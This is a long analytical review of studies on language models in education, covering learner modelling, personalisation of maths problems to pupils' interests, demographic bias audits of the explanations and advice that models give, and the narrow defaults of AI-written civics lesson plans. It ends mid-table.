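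In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how well a language model and a purpose-built system predicted whether a student's next answer would be right, given the student's past answers. They used records from ASSISTments, an American platform for mathematics homework. After cleaning, the records covered about 450,000 answers by 7,981 students.

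The purpose-built system used deep knowledge tracing, which trains a small neural network on many students' sequences of right and wrong answers. The language model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The team tested it both as released and after fine-tuning it on the same records.

The main measure, AUC, is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the system had given the right answer the higher chance of success. Deep knowledge tracing scored 0.83, the fine-tuned Llama 0.77 and the ordinary Llama 0.69. The ordinary Llama also greatly overestimated the chance of success, and at the usual cut-off it predicted only 20% of the wrong answers. Fine-tuning greatly improved this but took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while deep knowledge tracing trained in under a minute on a much cheaper one.

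The team also checked whether a student's estimated mastery rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one, as it should. The ordinary Llama moved its estimate the wrong way in 50% of cases and the fine-tuned version in 45%. Deep knowledge tracing did best, but its error rate was still high at 41%.

The experiment put the language model at a disadvantage because the prompt gave a quiz number and the name of the skill, such as adding and subtracting integers, but not the question itself. Ma and colleagues' test of course recommendations, which used bare ID numbers, had the same weakness. Hooshyar and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4 and another large model, GLM-4, matched specialised systems at predicting the next answer when given richer text. The results for one small model therefore don't establish what larger ones can do, but they suggest that a developer who already has thousands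 of answer records should use a method designed for such data.

More information in the prompt may not solve the problem either. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou with 75 real tutoring situations, each including the problem, the student's right and wrong steps and the available hints. Borchers and Shou removed one element at a time and compared the replies of three models, including GPT-4o. The replies changed detectably only when the student's wrong steps were missing. This suggests that the most useful thing a teacher can include in a request is the pupil's actual mistakes. The result also fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT neglected many of the variables in a long input.

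Hooshyar and colleagues recommend using a learner model to estimate what the pupil knows and a language model to write an explanation or exercise based on that estimate. This arrangement needs a stream of the pupil's answers, which a tutoring platform has but a teacher with a general chatbot usually doesn't.

### Do lessons about a student's interests fit better?

Teachers also ask models to rewrite material around sports, music or games. They hope pupils will pay more attention and draw on what they already know if they find a problem relevant. The evidence from before chatbots is mostly encouraging, and it suggests that it matters how closely the material matches a pupil's interests. Walkington, Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Lin, Lin, Zhang and Ginns, which estimated that closely matched material raised students' interest by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect.

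How closely a problem should tie its mathematics to a student's interest may depend on the student. In *Personalizing Algebra to Students’ Individual Interests in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Walkington found that students who rarely use numbers in their hobby may benefit most from a light reference to it. Those who already count and calculate in their hobby may gain more from problems that build on this. For instance, a basketball fan who follows shooting percentages could work with them directly, while another fan might only want the story to mention the team.

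Experts can be very enthusiastic about personalised text. Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) built PAGE, a system that adapts university course material to a student's subject and hobbies. It searches the web for links between the topic and the student's interests, then prompts a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to make at most two small adjustments to a passage without deleting core concepts or changing the logical structure. In one example, an explanation of neural networks compares training to practising a piece on the piano.

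Five experts ranked different versions of 60 passages without knowing who or what had written them, and two experts judged each passage. The researchers converted the rankings into scores, and PAGE averaged 82.4 while the original human text averaged 45.5. These scores only compare the versions with each other, so the human text's accuracy score of 55.5 does not mean that about half of it was correct.

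The human text was also bound to score lower on one of the six criteria, relevance to the particular student, because nobody had written it for that student. It scored 33.8, against 92.2 for PAGE. The experts didn't know the source of each passage, but a sudden mention of the piano would have been a strong clue that a passage was personalised. PAGE also scored higher on accuracy, 77.8 to 55.5, which is more surprising because the human text was its starting point. That criterion covered completeness as well as factual correctness, so the experts may have been rewarding fuller explanations.

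Without web retrieval, the same model's accuracy score fell to 53.7. Lim and colleagues conclude that retrieval is crucial for factual trustworthiness. But GPT-4o had the same retrieval and scored only 55.9, so retrieval alone doesn't explain PAGE's lead.

In a trial with 40 university students, the 20 who studied personalised material did better on a test straight afterwards than the 20 who studied the original, and found their material more engaging. The trial was a single session, and the researchers acknowledge that novelty may have played a part.

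PAGE asks each student about their interests, but a school teacher has to guess what will appeal to a whole class. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult this is. Seven American teachers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to rewrite problems from their seventh-grade mathematics curriculum, then assigned the resulting 143 problems to their classes, which had 521 students in total.

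The teachers needed 558 prompts, or about four per problem. Many of these prompts corrected stories that made no sense in ordinary life, even if the arithmetic may have worked. One teacher objected to a problem in which seventh-graders went shopping for curtain rods, and ChatGPT changed the rods to posters. Another pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. When ChatGPT turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, a teacher had to ask it to make the driver obey the speed limit.

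On a scale from 1 to 5, the students gave the personalised problems an average of 2.46 for being interesting and 2.53 for matching their interests. They called a problem uninteresting in 243 written comments and interesting in 163. Some students disliked the whole topic, while others liked the topic but not the example, such as a game they didn't play. The students did not rate the original versions, so it is unclear whether personalisation made the problems more or less appealing.

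Writing a problem took about four minutes on average, so one alternative version of a ten-problem assignment would take about 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped to make four versions to suit different interests but soon saw that this was unrealistic. Ratings were highest for problems that had taken three to five prompts. Teachers may have needed the extra prompts to fix weaknesses in the first draft, but the study can't rule out other explanations, such as students disliking the harder problems that also took more prompts to rewrite.

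A popular reference can also pull a lesson away from its learning outcome. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna reports that a chatbot recommended the game Minecraft for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. Minecraft is popular with children, but its world consists of blocks and has no true circles, so it's a poor ready-made setting for problems about radius and diameter. An inventive teacher could still make a good lesson out of it by asking how closely squares can approximate a circle.

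In *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such faults automatically. GPT-4o wrote each problem, and four AI checks tested whether it was relatable, realistic, readable and mathematically consistent with the original. If a problem failed a check, the system revised it, up to five times. Eight teachers used the system to make 212 problems and accepted 166 without further changes.

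The checks helped with realism, and students complained about realism in only six comments, but the checks did not always preserve the learning outcome. One problem about circles became a general problem about proportions, and the teacher had to type "please make it about circles". The mathematics may have been consistent, but a student could have solved the new problem without learning anything about circles.

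Matching students' tastes was no easier than before. Of the student responses about a problem's topic, 160 described something the student disliked or didn't do, and 83 described something they liked. A problem about Taylor Swift delighted one student who was listening to her at the time and annoyed another who couldn't stand her music. A system that lets each student choose a topic could avoid this, but then no teacher would see the problem before the student did.

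The personalised problems also scored as harder to read. Their Flesch–Kincaid grade averaged 6.6, compared with 4.4 for the originals, although the two versions were almost the same length. Some of the rise may come from names such as Spotify, which add syllables without making a sentence much harder. But Walkington and colleagues suspect that the model wrote at a grade 7 level because it had been told the students were seventh-graders. That level may be reasonable for most of the class, but a child who reads well below it would have been better off with the original.

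## Do recommendations change with the learner's background?

Suppose the teacher adds to the fractions request that the child is "from a low-income family". This contains no information about the child's reading or arithmetic. If the model then writes an easier worksheet, it has treated income as a sign of ability. Income is a demographic cue, which is anything in a prompt or record that signals a learner's background. Other possible cues include a first name, a disability, the name of a school or a gendered adjective ending.

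Researchers look for such effects with a paired test, in which they run the same request twice, change only one cue about the learner and compare the outputs. They repeat this over many topics because two outputs can differ for reasons unrelated to the cue.

### How does an audit work?

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, extended the paired test to 27 labels for a student, covering race and ethnicity, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. They added three reference labels, "beginner", "average" and "expert", to check the method, because a model that does the task correctly should give harder material to an expert than to a beginner. The team tested nine models and ran every experiment on three of them: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

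In the ranking task, the model receives several explanations of one topic, in random order, and picks one for a student with a given label. The largest set came from News in Levels, a website for people learning English, which publishes each story at three levels. For example, the easiest version of a story about a meteor shower describes dust from a comet coming near the earth, while the hardest describes particles that break off from "an astronomical body" and enter the atmosphere on parallel paths. Other sets had five levels, and one consisted of competition mathematics problems with their solutions.

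The result is a mean choice value:

MCV(m, s) = average, over all topics, of the level that model m picks for student s.

If a model picks levels 1, 2, 3 and 2 for "a low-income student" on four topics, the value is 2.

In the generation task, the model writes its own explanation of each of 207 topics for the student. Software then works out the reading grade of each text with Flesch–Kincaid and two similar formulas and averages the three. The mean grade level is

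MGL(m, s) = average, over all topics, of the reading grade of what model m writes for student s.

The prompts told the model to rely on "your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic" but gave it only the label, which encouraged guessing. An unbiased model could still have ignored the label and given every student the same level.

### What do the two bias scores measure?

Weissburg and colleagues wanted to compare results across tasks that use different scales, so they standardised them. Take a group of related labels, such as those for disability, and let F be either the mean choice value or the mean grade level. Then

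Z(m, s) = (F(m, s) − average of F over the group) / (standard deviation of F over the group).

They built two scores from the Z values. The mean absolute bias (MAB) is the average size of Z over the labels in the group, ignoring sign. The maximum difference bias (MDB) is the highest Z in the group minus the lowest.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the most important information, the size of the gap between labels. Suppose a group has two labels, and a model writes at grade 10.0 for one and 10.4 for the other. The average is 10.2, each label lies 0.2 away from it, and the standard deviation is also 0.2. The Z values are therefore −1 and 1, so the MAB is 1 and the MDB is 2. If the model instead writes at grades 6 and 12, the average is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. The Z values are again −1 and 1, so a gap of 6 grades gets the same scores as a gap of 0.4.

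Adding labels does not solve the problem, because the size of the gap still cancels out. With three labels, the MAB always lies between 0.82 and 0.94 and the MDB between 2.12 and 2.45, depending on where the middle label sits between the other two. The values also depend on the number of labels, and with six the MDB can reach 3.46.

This undermines one of the paper's main findings, that bias is highest for income and disability and lowest for sex and race. The printed formulas cannot support that ranking because they give large and small gaps the same score, and the appendix contains no other definition. The team may have used a slightly different calculation, such as standardising each topic separately and then averaging. That would measure how consistently a model favours one label over another, but not by how much.

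The division doesn't change the direction of a difference, so the scores can show which students get the harder text. The paper also reports a Friedman test, which ranks the labels on each topic to check whether the same ones consistently rank highest. For every group, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below one in a thousand. But with thousands of topics, the test can detect a difference too small to matter in a classroom.

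The size of a difference has to come from raw gaps, in levels or grades, or from an effect size such as Cohen's d:

d = (average for one group − average for the other) / (typical spread of individual explanations within a group).

Here a larger gap between the groups produces a larger d, because d divides the gap by the variation among individual explanations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A randomly chosen explanation from the higher group scores higher than one from the lower group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and about 71% when d is 0.8.

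### Which learners get easier material?

All three main models followed common stereotypes about disability, income and national origin when they wrote explanations themselves. For example, they used simpler language for disabled students than for non-disabled ones. Gemini also followed racial stereotypes, while GPT-4o and Llama gave mixed results on race. For sex, Gemini and Llama reversed the usual stereotype that male students are more able, and GPT-4o was mixed.

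The ranking task often gave the opposite result. GPT-4o picked easier news stories for "female" than for "male" students, but harder ones for "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent" students than for "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" ones. Gemini and Llama reversed the stereotypes in every group. The same model could therefore pick a harder text for a disabled student and then write an easier one.

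Judging by the reference labels, the generation task seems more reliable than the ranking task. The reading grade of the explanations that models wrote rose steadily with the label, from about 7 for a child to 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student, 17 for a graduate student and 20 for an expert. In the ranking task, many models gave "expert" and "high-income" students easier material than expected. Weissburg and colleagues treat these two labels as special cases, partly because GPT-4o, when asked to justify its choices, wrote that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations. But a model's account of its own choice is weak evidence. If the ranking task does not work for "expert", the reversed patterns for other labels are also hard to interpret.

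The researchers count shifts in either direction as harmful, because a text that is too hard can also hold a student back. This is reasonable when only the label has changed, since a stereotype and its reversal are then both guesses made without any information about the individual pupil.

Some differences do not show up in a reading grade. The models often answered "a Hispanic student" in Spanish, although the prompt was in English and they answered everyone else in English. A Hispanic pupil in an American school may not read Spanish. The readability formulas are designed for English, so these replies could also have distorted the Hispanic average. Llama refused some requests, more often for some groups than for others. A refusal leaves the learner with nothing to study, but the average reading grade misses it because there is no text to grade.

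The subject made little difference. The patterns were similar across seven kinds of news story and also appeared in the competition mathematics, where harder problems do not need longer words. They also changed little when the prompt told the model to act as the student instead of the teacher.

### How large are the gaps?

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports raw gaps for the same two tasks, using much fuller student profiles. The Indian profiles combined caste, income, disability, gender, location, type of college, school board and the language the student was taught in. The American profiles replaced caste with race and included the type of school. One read "Black from Ivy League from Rural area Public school Male low-income". The team sampled 100 profiles per country from about 5,000 possible combinations and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and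 GPT-OSS-20B. The problems came from the competition mathematics set and from JEEBench, which is based on India's entrance exam for engineering colleges.

The table shows three comparisons for GPT-4o mini's explanations of the JEEBench problems.

| Profiles compared | Mean reading grades | Gap (grades) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income, India | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| High and low income, United States | 11.23 and 10.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
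| Able-bodied and disabled, United States | 11.33 and 10.57 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

These gaps are small. A reader would probably not notice a half-grade difference between two worksheets, and the earlier punctuation example showed that splitting a few sentences can produce a larger one. The gaps are a concern because they consistently go in the same direction. A student who used such a tool every day for years would get slightly simpler explanations nearly all the time.

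Income had the most consistent effect, which was statistically significant in all four models, with effect sizes (d) from 0.21 to 0.81. The largest effect was in the ranking task, where Qwen picked material for high-income Indian students that was about 0.45 of a level above average on a five-level scale. When models wrote explanations of the same mathematics problems, the largest income effect was 0.42, for GPT-4o.

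Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that switching tools could reduce income bias, although they conclude that bias is similar across models and that switching would not help the affected students. In explanations of JEEBench problems written for American profiles, the income group furthest from the average was 0.90 grades away for Qwen, 0.42 for GPT-4o, 0.33 for GPT-4o mini and 0.05 for GPT-OSS-20B.

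The paper labels these distances "MAB", although they do not follow its formula for that score. In the American disability comparison, which has only two categories, the formula would always give 1, but the paper reports 0.38, exactly half the gap between 11.33 and 10.57. The figure is therefore a distance from the average, measured in ordinary grades. The results are more useful than the formula would suggest, because the numbers grow with the gap.

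The models usually gave disabled students simpler explanations, but GPT-OSS-20B gave disabled Indian students slightly more complex ones (d = 0.15). Gupta and colleagues link the reversal to that model's training, which focused on mathematical reasoning. That link is only a guess, since Qwen's explanations for the same group were also slightly above average in complexity.

The name of a student's college also affected the text. The models wrote more complex text for students at Ivy League universities or the Indian Institutes of Technology than for students at community colleges or Indian state colleges. Students at historically Black colleges and universities also got simpler text than Ivy League students (d = 0.28). That gap could reflect race, but it was close to the gap between community college and Ivy League students (0.24), so prestige alone might explain it. Comparing historically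 Black colleges with equally selective colleges that are not historically Black would help separate the effects of race and prestige.

### Does a small race or caste effect mean equal treatment?

Most comparisons by race or caste were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. For GPT-4o mini on the JEEBench problems, the difference between students in the General category and those from the Scheduled Castes, India's official term for the castes once treated as untouchable, was zero to two decimal places. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4o wrote simpler text on the mathematics problems for students described as partly Hispanic than for white students (d = 0.31).

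Despite these results, students of different races or castes could still be treated unequally in practice. The researchers included both rich and poor students in each caste's profiles. In real life, students from disadvantaged castes are more likely to be poor and to have gone to less prestigious schools. A model that ignores caste but simplifies its explanations for poor students would therefore still give students from the Scheduled Castes simpler material on average. The same reasoning applies to race in the United States.

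The effect of the language of schooling is harder to assess. Gupta and colleagues describe it as the largest single effect among Indian students, but its effect size (d) was only 0.14 to 0.26, well below the highest figures for income. For GPT-4o, it was not significant after correction. The researchers' claim seems to rest on the extremes. On the mathematics problems, every explanation in the most complex tenth went to a student taught in English. That is weak evidence about typical explanations, and GPT-4o's explanations of the same problems were on average slightly more complex for students taught in Hindi or a regional language.

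### Do several disadvantages add up?

Gupta and colleagues report a gap of 2.55 grades between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles when all the traits are combined. They argue that the combined effect of disadvantages is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

The evidence that these effects add up is stronger than the evidence that they compound. If low income lowers the reading grade by 0.4 and disability lowers it by 0.5, a disabled student from a poor family would get text 0.9 grades simpler even if the two effects were independent. Simple addition would therefore produce a combined gap larger than any single gap. It would also make the reading grades vary more as gender, income and caste were added to the profiles, which the researchers found. Comparing the two extremes among many profiles can also exaggerate the gap, because the lowest average may be partly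 due to chance.

One comparison hints that income and type of college have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. High-income students at an Indian Institute of Technology got explanations at grade level 11.26, and low-income students at a state college got explanations at 10.11, a gap of 1.15 grades. GPT-4o mini's separate gaps for income and type of college on the Indian JEEBench profiles add up to only about 0.8. However, each combination of income and college probably included only about ten of the 100 profiles, and those profiles may also have differed in disability or location.

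The effect of disability varied by caste, but it was not consistently larger for disadvantaged groups. It was 0.74 grades for students in the General category. The effect was larger for students from the Scheduled Tribes (1.06) but smaller for those from the Scheduled Castes (0.54), although both groups are disadvantaged.

Even if the effects of cues only add up, a school that checks one cue at a time would find only small differences and could miss a gap of a whole grade or more for a pupil to whom several cues apply. Even among students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology, disability lowered the reading grade by 0.68, although admission to one of these institutes is far better evidence of ability than anything else in the profile.

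### Does gender change which subjects a model suggests?

So far the question has been how hard the material is, but a model can also steer students towards different subjects. In some languages, students have difficulty asking for advice without revealing their gender. In Italian, for example, a man who can't decide on a degree writes "sono indeciso", while a woman writes "sono indecisa".

Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Names*, tested how much such endings matter. They asked 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend five Italian degree courses, in prompts that used masculine, feminine or neutral forms and gave no information about the student's interests or marks. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both the man and the woman, but added medicine, communication and biotechnology for the man, and nursing, language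 mediation and psychology for the woman.

The researchers scored each list by how prominent science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were:

STEM score = sum of the weights of the STEM courses, with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for first to fifth place.

A list with STEM courses in first and fourth place scores 5 + 2 = 7, and the maximum is 15. To compare two sets of lists, the team used the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of points the scores in one set would have to move to match those in the other. The table shows the distances for three ways of framing the request. "No gender" refers to requests without gendered words.

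| Request | Masculine and feminine | Masculine and no gender | Feminine and no gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a student" | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| "You are a student" | 2.62 | 0.26 | 2.36 |
| "My son" or "my daughter" | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| All three together | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The overall distance of 1.20 comes mostly from the second row, where the prompt begins "You are a student" and so tells the model to play the student's part. Few students would write a request that way, but developers do so to simulate learners, so the result is a warning to anyone who tests educational software on simulated girls and boys. For a real student or parent, the distance was about half a point out of 15, some of which may be ordinary variation between runs. When parents asked, the masculine form moved the scores further from the version without gender than the feminine form did.

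A second measure, based on the mix of all subjects, not just STEM, gives clearer evidence for ordinary requests. When students wrote in the first person, the distance between masculine and feminine requests was 1.05, while the distance between masculine requests and those with no gender was only 0.16, so a student who doesn't reveal a gender gets much the same subjects as a man. Women also got a wider range of subjects than men overall, so the models may be narrowing men's options as well as steering women away from STEM.

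Adding a typical Italian first name increased the overall STEM distance from 1.20 to 1.73. Across three measures, grammar alone accounted for 61% to 76% of the difference found with names. Removing names from a student's message would therefore leave much of the effect.

Newer models were not reliably less biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed less bias than the two older Gemini models, but Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the much older GPT-3.5 was among the least biased. Smaller models usually showed more bias than larger ones from the same company.

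### Do poorer students get less prestigious universities?

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, looked at advice on master's degrees. They created 360 profiles from 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes, and asked three small open models for three universities where the student would have a good chance of acceptance. They turned each university's place in the QS world rankings into a reputation score:

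reputation = (1200 − rank) / 1199.

The top university scores 1, and a university that is unranked or below 1,200th place scores 0. The table shows the average score for each economic class.

| Model | High class | Moderate class | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Mistral's score was 41% lower for the poorest students than for the richest, compared with 12% lower for Llama and 16% lower for Gemma. If every university had been ranked, Mistral's drop would correspond to a fall from about 44th place to about 513th.

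Some of this advice may be sensible, since the request mentioned finances and a student with little money may prefer a cheaper university close to home. But the request also covered the chance of acceptance, and being poor does not make an applicant less qualified. Shailya and colleagues point out that many universities offer scholarships, so a model that leaves out the top universities removes options the student could have had. A good adviser would mention both the cheaper university and the scholarship. The labels may also have influenced the result, because "low-class" is an insult in everyday English as well as a description of someone's finances.

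The models' suggestions also differed by gender. They suggested engineering and computer science more often to men, social sciences and development studies to women, and gender studies and social work to transgender students. These differences remained when the request mentioned an engineering background. The researchers scored how well the suggested programmes matched the student's field, from 0 to 1. Llama's average was 0.79 for men, 0.69 for women and 0.63 for transgender students, and Gemma's was 0.51, 0.45 and 0.35.

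A third measure, accessibility, is less reliable. It is meant to fall as the distance between the student's country and the university's grows. For high-class students, the formula's lowest possible score is about 0.135, for a university on the opposite side of the Earth, but the paper reports an average of 0.125 for Gemma. It also gives two different values for Llama's overall score. The reputation scores and subject matches are safer to use because they do not depend on the distance formula. However, all the models tested were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

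### Do these results apply to real requests?

The income results may matter in practice even though teachers seldom tell a chatbot how much a pupil's parents earn, because a model may infer a pupil's background from other cues. Weissburg and colleagues cite work by Kwako and Ormerod in which language models inferred students' backgrounds from their essays, which led to biased marks. They also cite studies in which models treated people differently because of their names or native language, and one in which a system for predicting scores was racially biased although it had no information about race. The Italian experiment shows that the cue can be small. School software may also pass along a pupil's record, which can list a disability or a home language.

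A cue that a model has to infer is probably weaker than one stated in the prompt. The gaps found for stated income therefore can't be assumed to appear when a prompt gives only a postcode, from which a model might infer income. The audits also asked the models to adapt to the student's background and gave them little else to adapt to. A teacher who asks for six exercises on adding fractions for "Jamal" isn't asking the model to adapt to his background. The effect may be smaller in that case, and a paired test that changes only the name could check this.

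Simpler text is not always worse. Gupta and colleagues accept that a student taught in Hindi might benefit from easier English, and they make no claim about which level is best. A long sentence full of rare words can be a bad explanation, in which case the privileged student gets the worse text. None of the four studies measured learning. But even if simpler English helps some students, the model assigned the level without any information about the student's English. Many people taught in Hindi read English very well, and a student who uses a wheelchair doesn't need shorter sentences.

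How much else the model knows about the student also matters. A tutoring system with months of a student's answers may have much better evidence of ability than a label, and Weissburg and colleagues suggest that a model might correct itself as it learns more about a student. But they also cite Wan and colleagues, who found that social biases persisted in chatbots even when the descriptions were more detailed. In the university study, the models still suggested social policy to women with an engineering background. However, the replies in Borchers and Shou's tutoring experiment depended mainly on the student's wrong steps, so a student's work may have more influence than a general description.

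A direct test would give a model the same reading score and fraction mistakes each time and change only the family's income. Benedetto and colleagues plan a similar test of degree advice, to see whether a student's stated interests affect the advice more than gender does.

The four studies used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small or cheap versions. Their results show that the problem exists and how to look for it, but the size of a gap in GPT-4o mini can't be used to estimate the gap in a current model. Newer models were not consistently better in the Italian study, so a school shouldn't assume that an upgrade has solved the problem.

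### What reduces the differences?

The simplest precaution is to state the need directly and leave out background that has no bearing on the task. For the fractions request, a teacher can write "reads at a grade 4 level, can compare fractions, adds the denominators by mistake" and leave out "from a low-income family". For a disabled pupil, the teacher can ask for large print or text that works with a screen reader without giving the diagnosis. In Italian, a student can write "Devo scegliere un corso di laurea" ("I have to choose a degree course"), which has no words that mark the student's gender. The Italian results suggest that a woman who does this will get roughly the same list as a man.

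This precaution has limits, because a pupil who pastes in an essay can't remove every sign of where they grew up, and sometimes the background is relevant. A student who needs a scholarship, for example, has to mention money, but it is safer to ask for the full range of options first and for funding advice afterwards.

Adding instructions to the prompt is less reliable. The United States and Britain accounted for between 52% and 80% of the models' suggestions, so Shailya and colleagues asked for universities that were "regionally accessible". Reputation scores fell from 0.74 to 0.50 for Mistral and from 0.85 to 0.54 for Llama. Nigerian universities did better, but Indian and Brazilian ones still scored zero on a measure that combined coverage and reputation. Llama's scores for Italy, Japan and Germany also dropped to zero.

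Developers can also adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In the Italian study, raising it from 0 to 0.6 reduced the differences in STEM scores by 26% on average, but the differences in the overall mix of subjects by less than 10%. Benedetto and colleagues conclude that the effect is too weak and inconsistent to rely on. A higher temperature also makes the replies less uniform in structure and harder for software to process.

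Switching models can reduce the differences tied to one part of a learner's background and leave those tied to another. GPT-OSS-20B's explanations hardly varied with an American student's income, but they did vary with disability, in the opposite direction from most models. A school or developer would have to test a model on the background details that its own learners are likely to reveal.

Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational tools offer explanations at several levels and let learners choose. The model then doesn't have to guess the learner's level, and a learner who finds one version too easy can switch to a harder one at once. This works only if the versions differ in difficulty, and Panigrahi and August found that models often fail to make them differ. Learners may also choose badly, for instance by always taking the shortest text. A short quiz before the first explanation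 would give the tool some evidence for choosing a starting level.

Changing the models themselves is harder. Shailya and colleagues suggest training methods that penalise unfair recommendations, but did not test any. Such training needs cases with known right answers, so that the model can learn which details to ignore. Experts can supply those answers. Nam and Demszky use a large collection of American classroom transcripts with expert judgements to study how irrelevant social details affect a model that evaluates teachers. The equivalent for learning resources would be a set of pupils whose reading levels and mistakes are known, together with material that their teachers had judged suitable.

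## Which teaching habits and viewpoints do models reproduce?

A paired test compares a model's outputs for two learners, so it can find a bias only if the model treats them differently. If the model gives every pupil the same narrow kind of lesson, the test finds nothing. For example, a teacher who asks for fractions practice may always get a worked example and ten sums, and never a wrong solution for the class to examine. This kind of lesson is a default, meaning what the model produces when nobody asks for anything else.

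### Where do the defaults come from?

The most likely cause is how often a habit or viewpoint appears in the training text. A model gives a high probability to whatever usually follows a request like the teacher's. If most lesson plans on the web open with a warm-up discussion and end with a quiz, the model will probably write a plan with the same structure. Similarly, its account of a voyage will probably take the explorer's side if most English accounts do.

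Later training can narrow the range further. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, which is called typicality bias. Suppose 60% of the lesson plans in the training text share one format. A model that matched that proportion would use the format 60% of the time, but if raters like it slightly better, this training could push the share to 90%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a supporting study by Liu, in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it.

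The most direct evidence that models reproduce what is frequent in their training text comes from outside education. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced what the model OLMo-7B wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures back to its training text. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the text, and none for some rare ones. It also favoured extremely common items regardless of the culture. Applying the same explanation to lesson formats and historical accounts is an inference, because OpenAI and Google don't publish their training text. Outsiders can't count, for example, how many of the civics lessons in it begin with a slide show.

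### What do AI-written civics lessons ask students to do?

Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of lesson plans, *Civic Education in the Age of AI*. They first asked ten local history teachers how they would request a lesson. Most wrote short, broad prompts, and only two said they would follow up. The team therefore used two short prompts, "Write a lesson plan for" and "Write a highly interactive lesson plan for", each followed by the name of one of the 53 standards in Massachusetts' eighth-grade civics curriculum.

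In August 2024, ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Copilot responded to these prompts with 310 plans containing 2,230 activities. Gemini produced no plans for seven standards, including some on elections and political protest. Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections that year.

The researchers sorted the activities using Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scale of six levels of thinking. The top three levels count as higher-order thinking. The table shows the percentage of activities at each level.

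| Level | What students do | In class | Homework and extension | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recall facts | 52 | 3 | 45 |
| Understand | Explain ideas | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Apply | Use information in a new situation | 21 | 44 | 24 |
| Analyse | Find connections between ideas | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluate | Justify a position | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Create | Produce something original | 2 | 20 | 4 |

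"Remember" covers teachers' presentations and icebreakers, which good lessons also contain, so a share of 45% is not a fault in itself. The bigger problem is that only 140 classroom activities reached the top three levels, so at least 170 of the 310 plans had none at those levels during the lesson. The homework column makes the chatbots look better than they should, because the team coded each list of extension ideas only by its most demanding item.

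The coding also depended on judgement. Many activities told students to "analyze" something when they would only explain it, and the researchers coded what they thought students would do. They settled disagreements by discussion.

Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson changed little. Gemini's share of "remember" activities fell from 61% to 43%, but its share of "create" activities went from 9% to 8%. The chatbots also used much the same sequence of introduction, activities, conclusion and assessment for lessons on the three branches of government as for lessons on political protest.

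### Whose history do the lessons include?

Trust and colleagues also coded each activity on a scale by the education scholar James Banks, which has four levels of multicultural content. A unit on the westward expansion of the United States shows how they differ:

- **Contributions:** the class hears about a few notable people from minority groups, perhaps on a special day.
- **Additive:** the teacher adds material on Chinese railroad workers but leaves the settlers' story as it was.
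- **Transformation:** students study the period through the accounts of those workers, of Indigenous people who lost their land and of formerly enslaved people who moved west.
- **Social action:** students also act on a related problem today, for instance by petitioning the town about a place name.

About 94% of the activities had no multicultural content. Roughly 6% were at the additive level and 0.2% were at the contributions level. One activity reached the transformation level, and none reached the social action level. A ChatGPT plan on political courage cited Abraham Lincoln's and John F. Kennedy's positions on civil rights but named no Black civil rights leader.

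The 94% figure counts every warm-up and quiz separately, which makes the gap look larger than it would to a teacher. *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* (Klein, 2025) reports that, counted by lesson, 25% of ChatGPT's lessons, 23% of Copilot's and 27% of Gemini's included some multicultural content. Trust told Klein that even these figures may be too high for other states, because the content appeared almost only where a Massachusetts standard was about a diverse group.

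### Do people write more varied material?

The civics study didn't include a comparable set of plans written by teachers, so it can't show that chatbots do worse than people. It cites research in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of thinking, and other research that found similar gaps in lessons sold on Teachers Pay Teachers.

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared mathematics problems and essay feedback written by humans and by language models. The human material was 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, an open American curriculum, and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on students' essays. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote problems for the same units and comments on the same essays.

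| Type of material | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that ask for a computation | 49 | 81 |
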